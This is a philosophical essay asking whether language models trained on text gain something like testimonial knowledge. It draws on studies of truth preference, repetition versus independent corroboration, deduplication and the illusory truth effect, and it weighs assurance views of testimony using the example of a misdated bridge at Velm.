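The 86-million-parameter model gives the correct solution 59.0% of the probability against random errors, nine points more than frequency alone would give it. The pairwise comparison suggests a 37-point lead over chance. The smaller models show no preference for the truth on the new measure, but their low scores don't show a preference for error either, because small models tend to put some probability on wrong answers they have never seen, even when their training text contains no errors.

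Against a coherent false rule, the correct solution had no advantage at any model size. The scores slightly below 50% are mainly due to the false solutions being a little shorter, since shorter strings tend to be more probable. In larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, the correct solution similarly scored about 55% to 57% against random errors and about 50% against a coherent false rule.

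Krestnikov now claims less than the title of his study does. In the first version, he argued that models prefer truths because truths are easier to compress, and he relied on two kinds of experiment. In one, the correct answer won 47% of pairwise comparisons, rising to 79% when he added a second false rule. On the new measure, its share went from 47.9% to 47.8%, so the apparent improvement came from splitting the probability of the errors. In the other, he made a false rule longer and harder to store, and again the correct answers gained only when the measure left out most of the possible errors. He has withdrawn both experiments as evidence for compression, which he now treats as the motivation for the work rather than a mechanism he has measured.

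Krestnikov did find that predictability matters. When a visible digit in each problem determined which error went with it, so that a model could learn to predict the error, the share for the correct answer fell to about 44%. The correct answer still beat the error in the training data, and the lower share may partly reflect less confidence in the arithmetic. The correct solution did have an advantage over one false rule, which corrupted only the first multiplication in a derivation. At 86 million parameters, the correct solution got 55.6% against that rule. Krestnikov has no measured explanation of why this rule was different.

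These results come from one author, who used formal mathematics and models far smaller than commercial ones, so the effect sizes shouldn't be taken as estimates for commercial models. The contrast between random and coherent errors is more persuasive because it held across a wide range of model sizes and in two model designs.

Even so, it gives little reason to expect a model to favor the true date for the bridge at Velm. A model that has learned algebra can predict the solution of an equation from the equation, but nothing about the bridge makes 1931 easier to predict than 1913. Krestnikov also altered Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names consistently, for example by changing every "Paris" to "Tokyo". The models he trained on a mixture of original and altered paragraphs ranked the original higher in only 46% to 49% of pairs. He draws no conclusion from replacing names at random, because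 there were too many possible false paragraphs for a fair test.

If a dozen writers each misprint a date in a different way, their errors may not reinforce one another. But if they all copy the same wrong date from one guidebook, training a model to predict text does not protect it from the error. A coherent false story may be harder to remove than a false detail. *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) describes a case, taken from real reports of bushfires, in which models lost a false number but retained the story of arson arrests that went with it.

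People also have trouble with consistent falsehoods. A girl whose schoolbooks all gave the same wrong rule for adding fractions wouldn't discover the mistake by reading more of them, but she might while cutting up a cake. Her advantage over the model is that she has evidence from outside the books, not that she reads them differently.

### Reasoning before predicting

Some recent methods have the model write out reasoning before it makes a prediction. This looks much more like a reader stopping to think about a sentence than an ordinary gradient update does. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. Where the next token was hard to predict, the model made eight attempts, each with reasoning followed by a prediction. An attempt earned a reward of 1 if its prediction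 matched the text and 0 if it didn't, and training made the reasoning in successful attempts more probable.

On the hardest tokens in a separate set of problems, this raised the model's accuracy from 20.4% with ordinary prediction to 23.8%. The model also did somewhat better on general exam questions. In a sample of its reasoning, the model tries to reconstruct a document by considering how educational texts usually continue and what came next "in the original".

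Other methods use the text as their standard in slightly different ways:

- *RLP* (2025) rewards a short piece of reasoning by how much it raises the logarithm of the probability of the actual next token, compared with predicting it without reasoning.
- *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) has the model reason about the next segment of text, and treats the segment that actually follows as the correct answer.
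- *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) rewards exact matches on some of the most uncertain tokens and uses ordinary prediction for the rest.

None of these rewards depends on whether the text is true. Suppose the page misprints the bridge's opening date as 1913, and the model would give "1913" a probability of 0.3 without reasoning. If it reasons correctly that the bridge probably opened in 1931, and this lowers the probability of "1913" to 0.1, the reward in RLP is the logarithm of 0.1/0.3, or about −1.1. If it reasons instead that guidebooks like this one usually repeat the misprint, and this raises the probability to 0.6, the reward is about +0.7.

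A model that gets better at predicting accurate text may also learn to work out what is true, and it might later use that ability to answer questions. Working out what follows from one line of a correct proof helps predict the next line, and knowledge of bridges helps predict what a careful historian will write about one. This seems to be a reason to expect such training to produce more true answers on subjects where the texts are good.

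But a reader needs to monitor a source mainly when the source might say something false, and in those cases training rewards predicting what the source says, true or not. A ghostwriter who finishes a politician's speeches works in a similar way. He may think hard about whether a claim is true, because the politician avoids lies that journalists can easily expose. But he includes what he thinks the politician would say, so if he concludes that the politician would tell a particular lie, he writes it down.

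These methods also have the model reason before it sees the next piece of text, whereas the woman balks after reading that the mayor was nine. They include no later step in which the model considers whether to believe that text.

One feature of Dong and colleagues' method resembles balking. Its learning algorithm compares the model's eight attempts at a token with one another, so if all of them are wrong, the model learns nothing from that token. A model that knew a little about steel would probably never guess 1391, so it wouldn't learn that date from the page. But it also couldn't learn any true date that it was unable to guess.

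## Reading a text once and reading it many times

Reading a claim many times can help a reader remember it, and it can also lead her to treat it as better supported. These effects are different, and repeated exposure during training could produce either one in a language model.

Suppose the woman is leading a guided walk tomorrow and reads the historian's page five times so that she won't forget the year. Rereading makes her more likely to remember 1931 when she is on the bridge, but it gives her no more reason to believe it than she had after the first reading. She would be making a mistake only if she took the rereading as further evidence that the historian was right.

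Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) illustrates this mistake with someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that its reports are true. Wittgenstein is discussing a person who isn't sure he has remembered when his train leaves, and who checks by picturing a page of the timetable. The picture can't confirm the memory unless the picture can itself be tested, because "justification consists in appealing to something independent".

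If a coffee stain covers a figure in one copy of a newspaper, a second copy will show what was printed, but it won't help you check whether the reporter got the figure right, since both copies would contain the same mistake. So whether two sources are independent depends partly on which mistake you are worried about.

### When a second report adds support

Alvin Goldman worked out when a second believer adds anything to the first, and his condition applies just as well to books. Let $H$ be the claim that the bridge opened in 1931, $X$ the fact that one book says so, and $Y$ the fact that another does. To see how strongly the two books together support $H$, we compare how likely they were to agree on 1931 if it is the right year with how likely they were to agree on it if it isn't:

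$$\frac{P(X, Y \mid H)}{P(X, Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

The last fraction shows how much support the second book adds. If its author copies the first book whatever it says, both probabilities are 1, so the fraction is 1 and multiplying by it changes nothing. The fraction is still 1 if he copies only 80% of the time, provided that he is just as likely to copy a wrong date as a right one. The second book adds support only if, given what the first one says, its author is more likely to agree when the date is right than when it is wrong.

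Goldman's example of people who fail this condition is a guru's followers, who believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers agreeing with him add no evidence beyond his own belief. Authors can meet the condition without working in complete isolation. Someone who reads the first book, looks for objections its author missed and then agrees with it can still add evidence.

Jennifer Lackey goes further and denies that dependent opinions are generally worthless. Zach Barnett, in *Belief Dependence* (2019), explains her argument with a logic exam. You're stuck on a problem, so you peek at your neighbours' answers. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad both have another, but you saw Chad copy from Beth. Lackey argues that whether Chad's answer counts depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's working, his agreement is some evidence that she made no slip. Even if he only satisfied himself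 that she is good at logic, you have a little more reason to think that she is. If he would have copied anything, his answer adds nothing, but Lackey attributes this to his irrationality and sees no need for a special rule about dependence.

Barnett answers with a case in which everyone is rational. Dawn tells the sex of chickens from how they move their heads, while millions of other people look at how they strut. Both methods are right 90% of the time, and nobody ever misapplies them. Dawn says that a passing chicken is female, and everyone else says that it is male. You shouldn't be almost certain that it's male, even though the millions haven't copied one another, because once you know what one of them thinks, you can predict what all the others will say. On Barnett's account, an opinion adds no support if you could have predicted it with certainty from opinions you had already counted.

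A hundred writers who each look up the Velm bridge in the same faulty database are in the same position as the strut-watchers. Even though none of them has copied another, their accounts together provide only as much evidence as one.

David Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general, and that its failure affects how we should think about rumours. If people tend to drop stories that clash with what they know, a rumour that has passed through ten people has survived ten chances of being dropped, which is some reason to believe it. But people who filter stories this way satisfy Goldman's condition, because they are more likely to repeat a true story than a false one. This defence of rumours is therefore compatible with the condition, and assumes only that people who pass on rumours are more discriminating than the guru's followers.

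A second historian who reads the same council minutes is a harder case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Kelly argues that counting someone's belief as well as the evidence she based it on means counting the evidence twice. His critics reply that a reliable person's judgement of the evidence is itself new evidence, as when a forensic expert concludes that the traces point to the defendant. If the critics are right, the second historian gives us more reason to think that the minutes give the year as 1931, but hardly any more reason to think that the clerk who wrote them got the year right.

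### Five reports and five copies

Suppose that before she opens any book, the woman gives 1931 a probability of 0.2, so the odds are 1 to 4. Suppose also that a book is four times as likely to give the year as 1931 if that is right as if it is wrong. One book multiplies the odds by 4, which makes them even and raises the probability to 0.5. Five independent books multiply the odds by 4 five times, which makes them 256 to 1 and raises the probability to about 0.996. If the other four books are copies of the first, they don't change the odds, and the probability stays at 0.5.

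Most real cases lie in between. Suppose each of the four later writers copies the first book with probability 0.7 and otherwise looks up the date himself, in which case he writes 1931 with probability 0.8 if it is right and 0.2 if it is wrong. He then agrees with the first book with probability 0.94 if 1931 is right and 0.76 if it is wrong, so each writer who agrees multiplies the odds that 1931 is right by about 1.24. Four such writers raise the probability from 0.5 to about 0.70, whereas a single independent writer would raise it to 0.8.

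The toy gradient update on the historian's page raised the probability of "1931" from 0.10 to 0.31. Processing the same page again gives the model no new evidence about the bridge, but the software still applies the same formula to the new probabilities. The score of "1931" rises by 0.69 and the score of "1913" falls by 0.41, so the probability of "1931" rises to 0.56 and that of "1913" falls from 0.41 to 0.25.

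| Times 1931 appears | Reader, independent reports | Reader, copies of one report | Toy update, same page each time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.996 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

The last column gives the probability of a token after certain words, while the others give a degree of belief, but their trends can still be compared. If a reader knows that she is looking at copies, her degree of belief stops rising at 0.50. Under the toy update, the token's probability keeps rising, and would approach 1 if the model never saw a text that contradicted the claim.

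Each repetition adds less than the one before only because the token has become less surprising, not because training discounts copies. If a second historian had gone to the archives and happened to write the fifth text in the same words, the update would be just as small.

### What exposure does in training

During pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of other text between one exposure to a page and the next, so the page's effect can fade before the model sees it again. Chang and colleagues (2024) measured this in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* by resuming the training of partly trained OLMo models and adding passages of invented facts. Each exposure immediately made the facts more probable. The gain then shrank as training continued on other text, and it shrank faster when the passages had been repeated word for word than when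 they had been paraphrased. If the next exposure comes too late, little of the gain may remain, which would help explain why models are bad at rare facts.

In a study of knowledge storage and extraction, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. In one version, each person had a single biography, which the model saw many times in identical words. The model learned to reproduce the biographies, but after finetuning on questions about half of the people, it correctly answered only about 10% of the questions about the other half. When each person had five differently worded biographies with the sentences in varying order, it answered about 97% correctly.

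The rewordings contained no new information about anyone, so they can't have given the model more evidence. They did make the facts usable outside their original wording, which a belief-like state requires. Slocum and colleagues found something similar with their implanted falsehoods, where varied documents helped most on indirect questions. A model that has seen one page a thousand times may be able to recite it without having anything we would call a belief about the bridge.

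These experiments used invented facts, inserted on a schedule that the researchers chose. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied facts that a model had learned from its ordinary pretraining data. They tested saved versions of OLMo-7B from throughout its pretraining, up to about 1.7 trillion tokens, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. They estimated how often the training text supported a fact by counting the documents that mentioned both of its parts, such as France and Paris.

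By 50,000 steps, or about 209 billion tokens, the model answered roughly 80% of the English questions correctly, and improved very little after that. The correlation between the logarithm of a fact's frequency and the probability of recalling it was weak after 5,000 and 10,000 steps, strong by 30,000, and 0.93 at 400,000. In Russian, the model had almost perfect recall of facts that appeared in more than 1,000 documents.

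The correlation of 0.93 describes how the rate of recall rises with frequency, not how well frequency predicts whether the model will recall a particular fact. Liu and colleagues also tried to predict recall fact by fact, using only a cutoff on the number of documents. The best cutoff for English, 108 documents, predicted recall correctly 82% of the time. Since the model got about 80% of the English facts right, predicting that it recalls everything would be almost as accurate. For French and Spanish, the predictions were right only 64% and 60% of the time.

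The model could recall some facts in languages whose training text hardly mentioned them, mostly because it had learned them from English text. This transfer was limited and worked mainly for certain relations involving names, but it shows that a model can learn a fact from one wording and recall it in words that the training text rarely or never used for it. Liu and colleagues mention a parallel study by Merullo and colleagues (2025), which found that frequency strongly predicts recall in English and also predicts when a model comes to represent a relation, such as the one between countries and their capitals, in a simple, regular form.

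This evidence doesn't show whether models treat repetition as corroboration. A count of documents doesn't separate copies from independent reports, and it includes documents that mention France and Paris without saying that Paris is the capital of France. The tested facts were also true, so a model that merely retained what it saw often could get the same results as one that properly weighed the agreement of many writers. Frequently mentioned facts probably differ from rare ones in other ways too, such as appearing in more varied wording.

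The experiment by Li and colleagues on conflicting biographies comes closer. Their model ordinarily favoured newspapers over novels, but it switched when the novels' version had nine times as much support. A good reader might also switch if she thought the novels were independent of one another. To find out whether training distinguishes independent reports from reports that share a source, one could give a model ten reports that all credit the same guidebook for one bridge's date and ten reports from separate archives for another's, then compare its confidence in the two dates, which none of these studies did.

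### Removing duplicates and repeating good pages

Developers remove many duplicates before training. Web crawls are full of legal notices, syndicated news stories and product descriptions that appear on thousands of sites. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2022), Lee and colleagues found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web text. Models they trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about ten times less often. Developers usually remove duplicates to reduce this recitation and save computation, but doing so also stops some copies from counting as extra support for a claim.

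One method looks for long stretches of identical text. Another catches near-copies by breaking each page into short, overlapping sequences of words. If two pages share most of these sequences, the software drops one.

Neither method catches a thorough paraphrase. "The bridge at Velm was opened in 1931" and "Traffic first crossed Velm's new bridge in 1931" have no three-word sequence in common, although the second writer may have got the date from the first. Suppose a guidebook misprints the year, 1,000 pages contain its sentence word for word, and another 40 paraphrase it. Three writers have checked the council minutes and give the right year. Removing exact copies reduces the pages with the misprint from 1,040 to 41, but a model that matched the remaining proportions would still give the misprint 93% of the probability.

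Deduplication software can also make the opposite mistake. If two inspectors independently date the bridge but fill in the same standard form, the software may discard one report as a duplicate because it compares only their wording. Whether the reports corroborate each other depends on how each inspector came to write what he did.

After removing duplicates from the training text, developers often repeat some of what remains. The Olmo 3 developers repeated the pages that their quality classifier scored highest, and a developer who runs out of good text can go through the whole collection more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that up to about four passes over the same text improved a model's predictions of unseen text nearly as much as the same amount of fresh text. Further passes helped less and less.

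Repeating everything equally doesn't favour one date over another, because the misprint and the correction each appear four times. Repeating only the best-written pages favours the dates on those pages. This may help if well-written pages are more accurate, but then the reason to favour them is their quality, and rereading them adds no evidence about the bridge.

Developers also produce paraphrases on purpose. For *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), Maini and colleagues had a language model rewrite web pages in several styles, then trained new models on both the rewritten and the original pages. The new models learned more efficiently, as the results on the invented biographies suggest they would. But if the original page has the wrong year, a faithful rewrite will have it too. Paraphrasing can therefore make a claim easier for a model to learn while also making one source look like several.

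### How people respond to repetition

Human readers, too, sometimes confuse how well they remember a statement with how well it is supported. People tend to find a statement more credible because they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students on three occasions, two weeks apart, to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true. The students' ratings rose for statements that appeared every time, whether true or false, but not for the others.

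Fazio and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found that repetition raised truth ratings even for falsehoods that contradicted what participants knew, such as the claim that a sari is the short pleated skirt that Scots wear. A common explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. Udry and Barber (2024) review the many later studies, which have found the effect with misinformation as well as harmless trivia.

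Copies that look like separate reports can fool people too. In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil describe experiments in which people read several news articles that agreed about, for example, the prospects of Japan's economy. For one group, each article relied on a different source, and for a second group, all the agreeing articles relied on the same one. Both groups were about equally convinced. The second group were like someone who counts the guru's followers, except that they could have noticed the shared source if they had looked for it.

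Reber and Unkelbach (2010) argue that familiarity can be a reasonable guide to truth if most of the statements a person meets are true. There is usually one right answer to what year a bridge was built and many wrong ones, so if writers make mistakes independently, the year you have seen most often is probably right. This reasoning fails when many people repeat the same mistake.

### Repetition inside a prompt

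Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested something like the newspaper example on 13 open models with between 3 and 72 billion parameters. They gave each model two tables with conflicting facts about an invented person, place or thing, such as two dates of birth for the same person, and asked which answer was right. They labelled the tables with made-up sources to measure how far a label shifted the model's answer. The models' answers generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users.

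They then set one government table against two identical tables from social media:

- When both social media tables carried the same user's name, all 13 models came to favour the social media answer. The repetition shifted their preferences by an average of 30.04 points.
- When the two tables carried different users' names, the average shift was 33.90 points.
- When the two different users were named together at the top of a single table, the shift was only 6.17 points, and the models stuck with the government.

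The models responded much more to seeing the first user's table twice than to learning that a second user agreed with it. On Goldman's condition, the second copy deserves no extra weight because it isn't a new witness. The second user's agreement could deserve some, depending on how he got the information.

Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually didn't restore their original ranking of the sources. Schuster and colleagues then finetuned one small model, Gemma-3-4B, to give the same answer with and without a repeated table. Together with a prompt about credibility, this cut the effect of repetition in the contest between government and social media from 33.2 points to 7.2, even though the finetuning had used only newspapers and private individuals as sources. So language models don't inevitably prefer repeated text.

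This experiment tested text in the prompt, which doesn't change a model's parameters, so it doesn't show how a thousand exposures in pretraining affect a belief-like state. A model could be easily swayed by a table repeated in its prompt but learn more selectively from pages repeated in pretraining, or the reverse. The models also had to choose an answer without reasoning first, and the tables were about invented things, so the models had no prior knowledge of the subject to use. A model might do better with either reasoning or prior knowledge.

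### Whether the number of exposures matters

Needing many exposures to learn a fact is a superficial difference between a language model and a human reader. A man with a poor memory might have to read thirty times, over several months, that a bridge opened in 1931 before he remembers it, while his sister remembers it after reading the same book once. If they are otherwise alike, no theory of testimony implies that her belief is justified and his isn't. The difference is also smaller than it first appears, because most of us have encountered the facts we know best, such as that Canberra is the capital of Australia, more often than we could count.

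Treating repetition as corroboration matters more, though it doesn't always leave a belief unjustified. If the historian's word was enough to justify the woman's belief, the belief is still justified after she reads four copies of it, but she is surer than she should be. Repetition does more harm when the first report wasn't enough on its own, or when she lets copies outweigh a better source. Suppose she has seen 1931 in so many leaflets that she ignores the 1934 carved into the parapet. The carving is a defeater for her belief, and her only reason for dismissing it is that she has read many copies of a single claim.

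Reductionists should mind this most, because they think a reader's reasons matter, and the number of copies is a bad reason for extra confidence. They can excuse a reader who had good grounds to think the leaflets were independent but was wrong. It's harder to excuse the toy update this way, because its size doesn't depend on any view about where the texts came from. If a trained model had learned to discount copies, that would be a reply, but the exposure studies don't show that it has.

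Anti-reductionists can say that the first report already entitled the woman to her belief, and that the copies do harm only if they stop her from responding to a reason for doubt. For a reliabilist, the answer depends on the training text. Where writers mostly check things for themselves, the most frequent claims will tend to be true, and a process that favours them may be reliable enough even though it can't distinguish a copy from a new report. If everyone looks up an obscure bridge in the same guidebook, the process will be about as reliable on that bridge as the guidebook is.

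## Learning from text that is addressed to someone else

The historian wrote his page for people who wanted to know about Velm, not for a language model, and repeating it in training doesn't change that. He may have died before anyone built a model that could learn from him. On most theories of testimony, the intended audience hardly seems to matter. But on the assurance view, a speaker justifies a hearer's belief by vouching for the claim to her, and the historian didn't vouch for anything to the model.

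### What a speaker gives the person he addresses

In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran (2005) distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement. If a known liar gives you his alibi and a security camera confirms it, you believe the alibi without believing him. Moran holds that someone who tells you something openly takes responsibility for its truth, and that this gives you a different kind of reason to believe it than ordinary evidence does.

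One argument that speech is more than evidence compares it with a footprint, which is good evidence partly because nobody left it to convince you. A planted footprint is worse than none. Speakers choose their words to convince people, so if their words were only evidence, we should trust them less on learning that they spoke deliberately. But a man's statement that he locked the door counts for more when he makes it deliberately than when he mumbles it in his sleep.

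Hinchman's *Telling as Inviting to Trust* (2005) describes telling as an invitation to trust the speaker. In the paper's example, a woman sees that a man needs to know the time and tells him it is noon. If he doesn't take this as any reason to believe that it is noon, he slights her. He doesn't slight her if he has just seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, because then he mistrusts only the watch. If he instead overhears her telling someone else the time, he can dismiss what she says without slighting her, because she hasn't invited him to trust her.

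On Hinchman's account, the woman has told the man the time once he recognises her invitation to trust her. A reason to believe that it is noon is then available to him, but he acquires it only if he trusts her. He needs no evidence that she is reliable, but she must be trustworthy on the subject, and there must be no good evidence against her that he ought to be aware of.

A speaker who tells a hearer something also gives the hearer the right to hold her to account. In Hinchman's example, Stephen wants Anna to realise that she was cruel to her mother, but he doesn't want to have to defend the accusation. So he says, as if thinking aloud, that some of her remarks seemed a bit cruel. If this works, Anna gets evidence that he thinks so, but no right to demand that he justify it.

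Nickel explains in *Assurance views of testimony* how this right can support the assurance view. If your friend Frost tells you that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library, and you repeat it to Macy, she may ask how you know. You can refer her to Frost instead of searching the catalogue yourself. Defenders of the assurance view say that reductionists can't explain this, because if you had treated Frost's word as evidence, you would be responsible for weighing it properly.

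### The overhearer

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jennifer Lackey objects that receiving an assurance doesn't seem to make a belief better founded. Suppose your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn is eavesdropping. She is as good a judge of testimony as you are, knows the same things about your friend, and, like you, has no reason to doubt him. You both believe that the shop is open. Only you received an assurance, but it's hard to see how your belief is better than hers.

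An assurance theorist can reply that Evelyn is justified too, but by evidence. Hinchman says an overhearer has to infer that the claim is true from the speaker's being trustworthy on the matter and having shown that he believes it. He explicitly accepts Elizabeth Fricker's reductionism for overhearers and rejects it only for the people a speaker addresses. You and Evelyn might then be equally well justified in different ways, just as one person can know it's raining from looking outside and another from hearing it on the roof. If the shop turns out to be shut, you can complain to your friend that he misled you, but if Evelyn complains, he can reply that he wasn't talking to her.

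This reply explains how Evelyn can be justified, but it doesn't explain how an assurance justifies anyone. The right to complain doesn't make it any more likely that the shop is open. Nickel gives the example of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist who based much of his work on fraudulent data. Stapel was well trained and published in respected journals, and his colleagues and doctoral students had his assurance, but what he told them was false. In *The Presumption of Assurance*, Faulkner (2021) tries to explain how assurance justifies by saying that tellings give reasons because people trust them. He adds that trust gives reasons by a general logic that applies equally to beliefs based on evidence, which makes reasons from trust look less different from reasons from evidence.

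A better answer, which Nickel develops from Hinchman's later work, is that speakers adjust what they say to the people they address. Henrik wonders whether some leftovers are still edible, and Serena assures him that they are. Nickel imagines that Henrik instead learns from a belief-reading machine that Serena thinks they are edible. This may not be enough for him, because he may recently have had food poisoning and need a higher standard of safety than she does. If Serena tells him herself, she can take his needs into account.

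An overhearer can be worse off than the person addressed. If Serena tells a brother who eats anything that the leftovers are fine, Henrik, who overhears her, shouldn't rely on it. Much of the text used in pretraining has this problem. A joke between friends may look like a report, and "the bridge is closed tomorrow" is no use to anyone who doesn't know when it was written. But this is a reason to worry about particular texts rather than all text addressed to someone else. Evelyn needs to know exactly what you need to know, so she loses nothing by not being addressed.

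Philosophers also disagree about whether overhearers lack the rights of the person addressed. McMyler argues in *The epistemic significance of address* (2013) that only addressees may pass responsibility for justifying their beliefs back to the speaker, and he says he is opposing an overwhelming consensus. Krista Lawlor thinks bystanders may challenge the speaker too. Nickel cites empirical evidence from John Turri that people don't ordinarily give bystanders this right, but suggests that privacy may be the reason. It can be rude to demand that a stranger defend what he said to someone else, even if his words gave you just as good a reason for belief.

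Some versions of the assurance view don't need an addressee. On what Nickel calls norms of assertion views, hearers are entitled to believe an assertion because the speaker is subject to a rule such as "assert only what you know". An overhearer can rely on the speaker being subject to this rule as well as anyone else can. The missing addressee is a serious problem for the claim about Velm only on the versions that treat an assurance as something one person gives to another, like a promise.

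These versions also require a lot of the hearer. On Hinchman's definition, you must recognise that the speaker intends you to gain a reason for belief by recognising that very intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, children usually can't understand other people's thoughts about thoughts until they are five or six. If a three-year-old can still be justified in believing her father when he says lunch is ready, some testimonial justification doesn't depend on recognising an assurance.

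### Diaries, letters and books

When the astronomer wrote in her diary that the sky was cloudy on January 25th, she wasn't addressing the colleague who later found the entry. Hinchman allows that people can tell things to themselves, so perhaps she was telling her future self. On his view, the colleague doesn't learn about the weather from her testimony as her future self would. He is an overhearer with evidence of what she believed, though that evidence may be excellent, since she had little reason to lie in her own diary.

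Suppose the historian wrote to his sister in a private letter that the bridge at Velm opened in 1931, and the woman buys the letter at an auction. He told his sister the date but didn't tell the woman. If the woman understands the letter and knows as much about him as his sister does, it is odd to say that his sister's belief is justified because he told her, while the woman's is not.

A published book is less like an overheard conversation. Hinchman counts a journal's readers among the people a writer can tell something, so a writer needn't know his readers individually. A book can be an open invitation to anyone who reads it, and readers can complain if it misleads them. If the historian had been careless about the date, the woman could reasonably say that he had misled her, even though she was born after he published the book.

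It's harder to say where the invitation stops. Hinchman imagines someone who means to invite only the people on her block to a party, but posts the invitations so carelessly that people from neighbouring blocks think they are invited too. She could reasonably say that they weren't, though she would have to take responsibility for the confusion. Most authors who published before language models existed never considered whether they were inviting software, but they never considered readers in the twenty-third century either, and we wouldn't say that those readers were only eavesdropping. If a book is addressed to anyone who can understand it, a model is excluded only if it can't recognise and accept the invitation.

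Some writers don't invite anyone to trust them. Nickel's example is students' exam answers, which are assertions that the students don't expect others to rely on. Hinchman holds that if you say the Liar Paradox is older than someone thinks, but add "don't take my word for it" and name a book, you have withdrawn the telling but not the assertion. Wikipedia similarly states in its disclaimer that it doesn't guarantee the validity of its articles. On a strict reading of Hinchman, both a reader who believes a Wikipedia article and a model trained on it have evidence but no assurance.

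### Informants and unwilling witnesses

The philosopher Edward Craig, in *Knowledge and the State of Nature* (1990), distinguishes informants from sources of information. An informant tells you something, whereas you can learn from a source of information even if it tells you nothing. A guest who comes in dripping wet is a source of information about the weather, and becomes an informant if she says that it's raining. Craig thinks informants are special because they can cooperate with you, for example by working out what you need to know and volunteering it.

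Marc Bloch drew a similar distinction between historical documents in *The Historian's Craft*, published posthumously in 1949. Some authors, like Herodotus, meant to inform later readers, while others left records, such as a merchant's accounts, for different purposes. Bloch called these records "witnesses in spite of themselves". He acknowledged that people forge charters and lie in business letters, but at least they didn't do so to deceive historians. He thought historians could also learn from what writers of deliberate accounts revealed unintentionally. Many medieval lives of saints, for example, are useless as biographies, but historians can learn a lot from them about how their authors lived and thought.

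Pretraining treats what an author means to tell readers and what he reveals unintentionally in the same way. Suppose a historian writes that a bridge opened in 1931, and his text also shows that he dislikes the next town and can't spell "parapet". He meant to tell readers only about the bridge, but the training loss also rewards the model for predicting his sneers and misspellings. A human reader can be more selective. For example, a scholar reading a saint's life can believe the author about the monastery's food but not about the miracles.

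The model is therefore better described as overhearing an informant. The historian differs from a tree ring because he looked up the date and stated it clearly so that people who didn't know it could learn it. The model benefits from this work, just as Evelyn benefits from your friend's knowing about the shop. But the historian isn't the model's informant in Craig's full sense, because he never thought about what the model needed to know.

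### Learning what no text asserts

A model can also learn something that its training texts hardly ever state. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) starts from Aaron Beck's theory, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy, that core beliefs about ourselves shape how we react to events. The researchers had another model, GPT-4o, write brief first-person reactions to everyday situations as someone holding one of six beliefs: that they are worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. Each belief had about 343 reactions, and at most 1.2% of them contained a word naming that belief.

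The researchers finetuned ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on one belief at a time. They then gave the models a questionnaire written by clinicians. Each item describes a situation and offers six replies, one for each belief. The researchers took the reply with the highest probability, adjusted for length, as the model's choice.

Some questions were of kinds the training hadn't covered, such as why an event happened or what the person would do about it. On these, the models chose the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, compared with an average of 17% before training. Training on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events didn't have this effect in the three models where the researchers tried it. The training also affected unrelated tasks. Models trained on reactions from the belief of being incapable chose "I don't know" about three to six times as often as models trained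 on the opposite belief, on factual questions that both could answer correctly.

The researchers studied models that had already learned to follow instructions, not pretraining itself. They trained a small add-on to each model, with instructions to reply as an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. Every reaction in a set came from a single belief, unlike in ordinary web text, and mixing in reactions from a second belief weakened the effect. Changing or removing the instructions also reduced the effect, to between 44% and 88% of its original size. The researchers use "belief" to mean only a pattern of responses, and they didn't test whether that pattern would survive contrary evidence.

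A human reader can also learn things that a writer doesn't say. You might gather from a friend's letters that he thinks he is incapable, but you would be learning about him. When Wu and colleagues presented the reactions as the thoughts of someone called Sam, the models' judgements about Sam, themselves and Jordan, who had never appeared in training, changed by similar amounts. If a woman read Sam's diary and came to believe that she and Jordan were incapable, we wouldn't say that she had accepted Sam's testimony.

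No theory of testimony should count such a state as justified by testimony, because nobody said that the model was incapable. This doesn't refute the claim about Velm, since the historian did say the bridge opened in 1931. But it shows that a model can learn something from text without learning it through testimony.

### Nobody to question

If the historian told the woman about the bridge over dinner, she could ask which records he had used, but she can't ask his book. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates complains that questioning a written text only gets you the same words again, and that texts reach people they aren't meant for as well as people they are. These are separate problems, and a model in pretraining has both, because it can't reply to the writer and isn't the intended audience.

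The lack of conversation is a superficial difference between a model and a reader. If the woman could question the historian, the historian might explain that "opened" means opened to traffic, or become evasive about the minutes, which would be a warning sign. She can't question an author who has died, but no major theory implies that she can't learn the date from that author's book. Even on the assurance view, the author has told her something, though she can no longer hold the author to account, much as a shopper's guarantee can remain valid after the company that issued it goes bankrupt.

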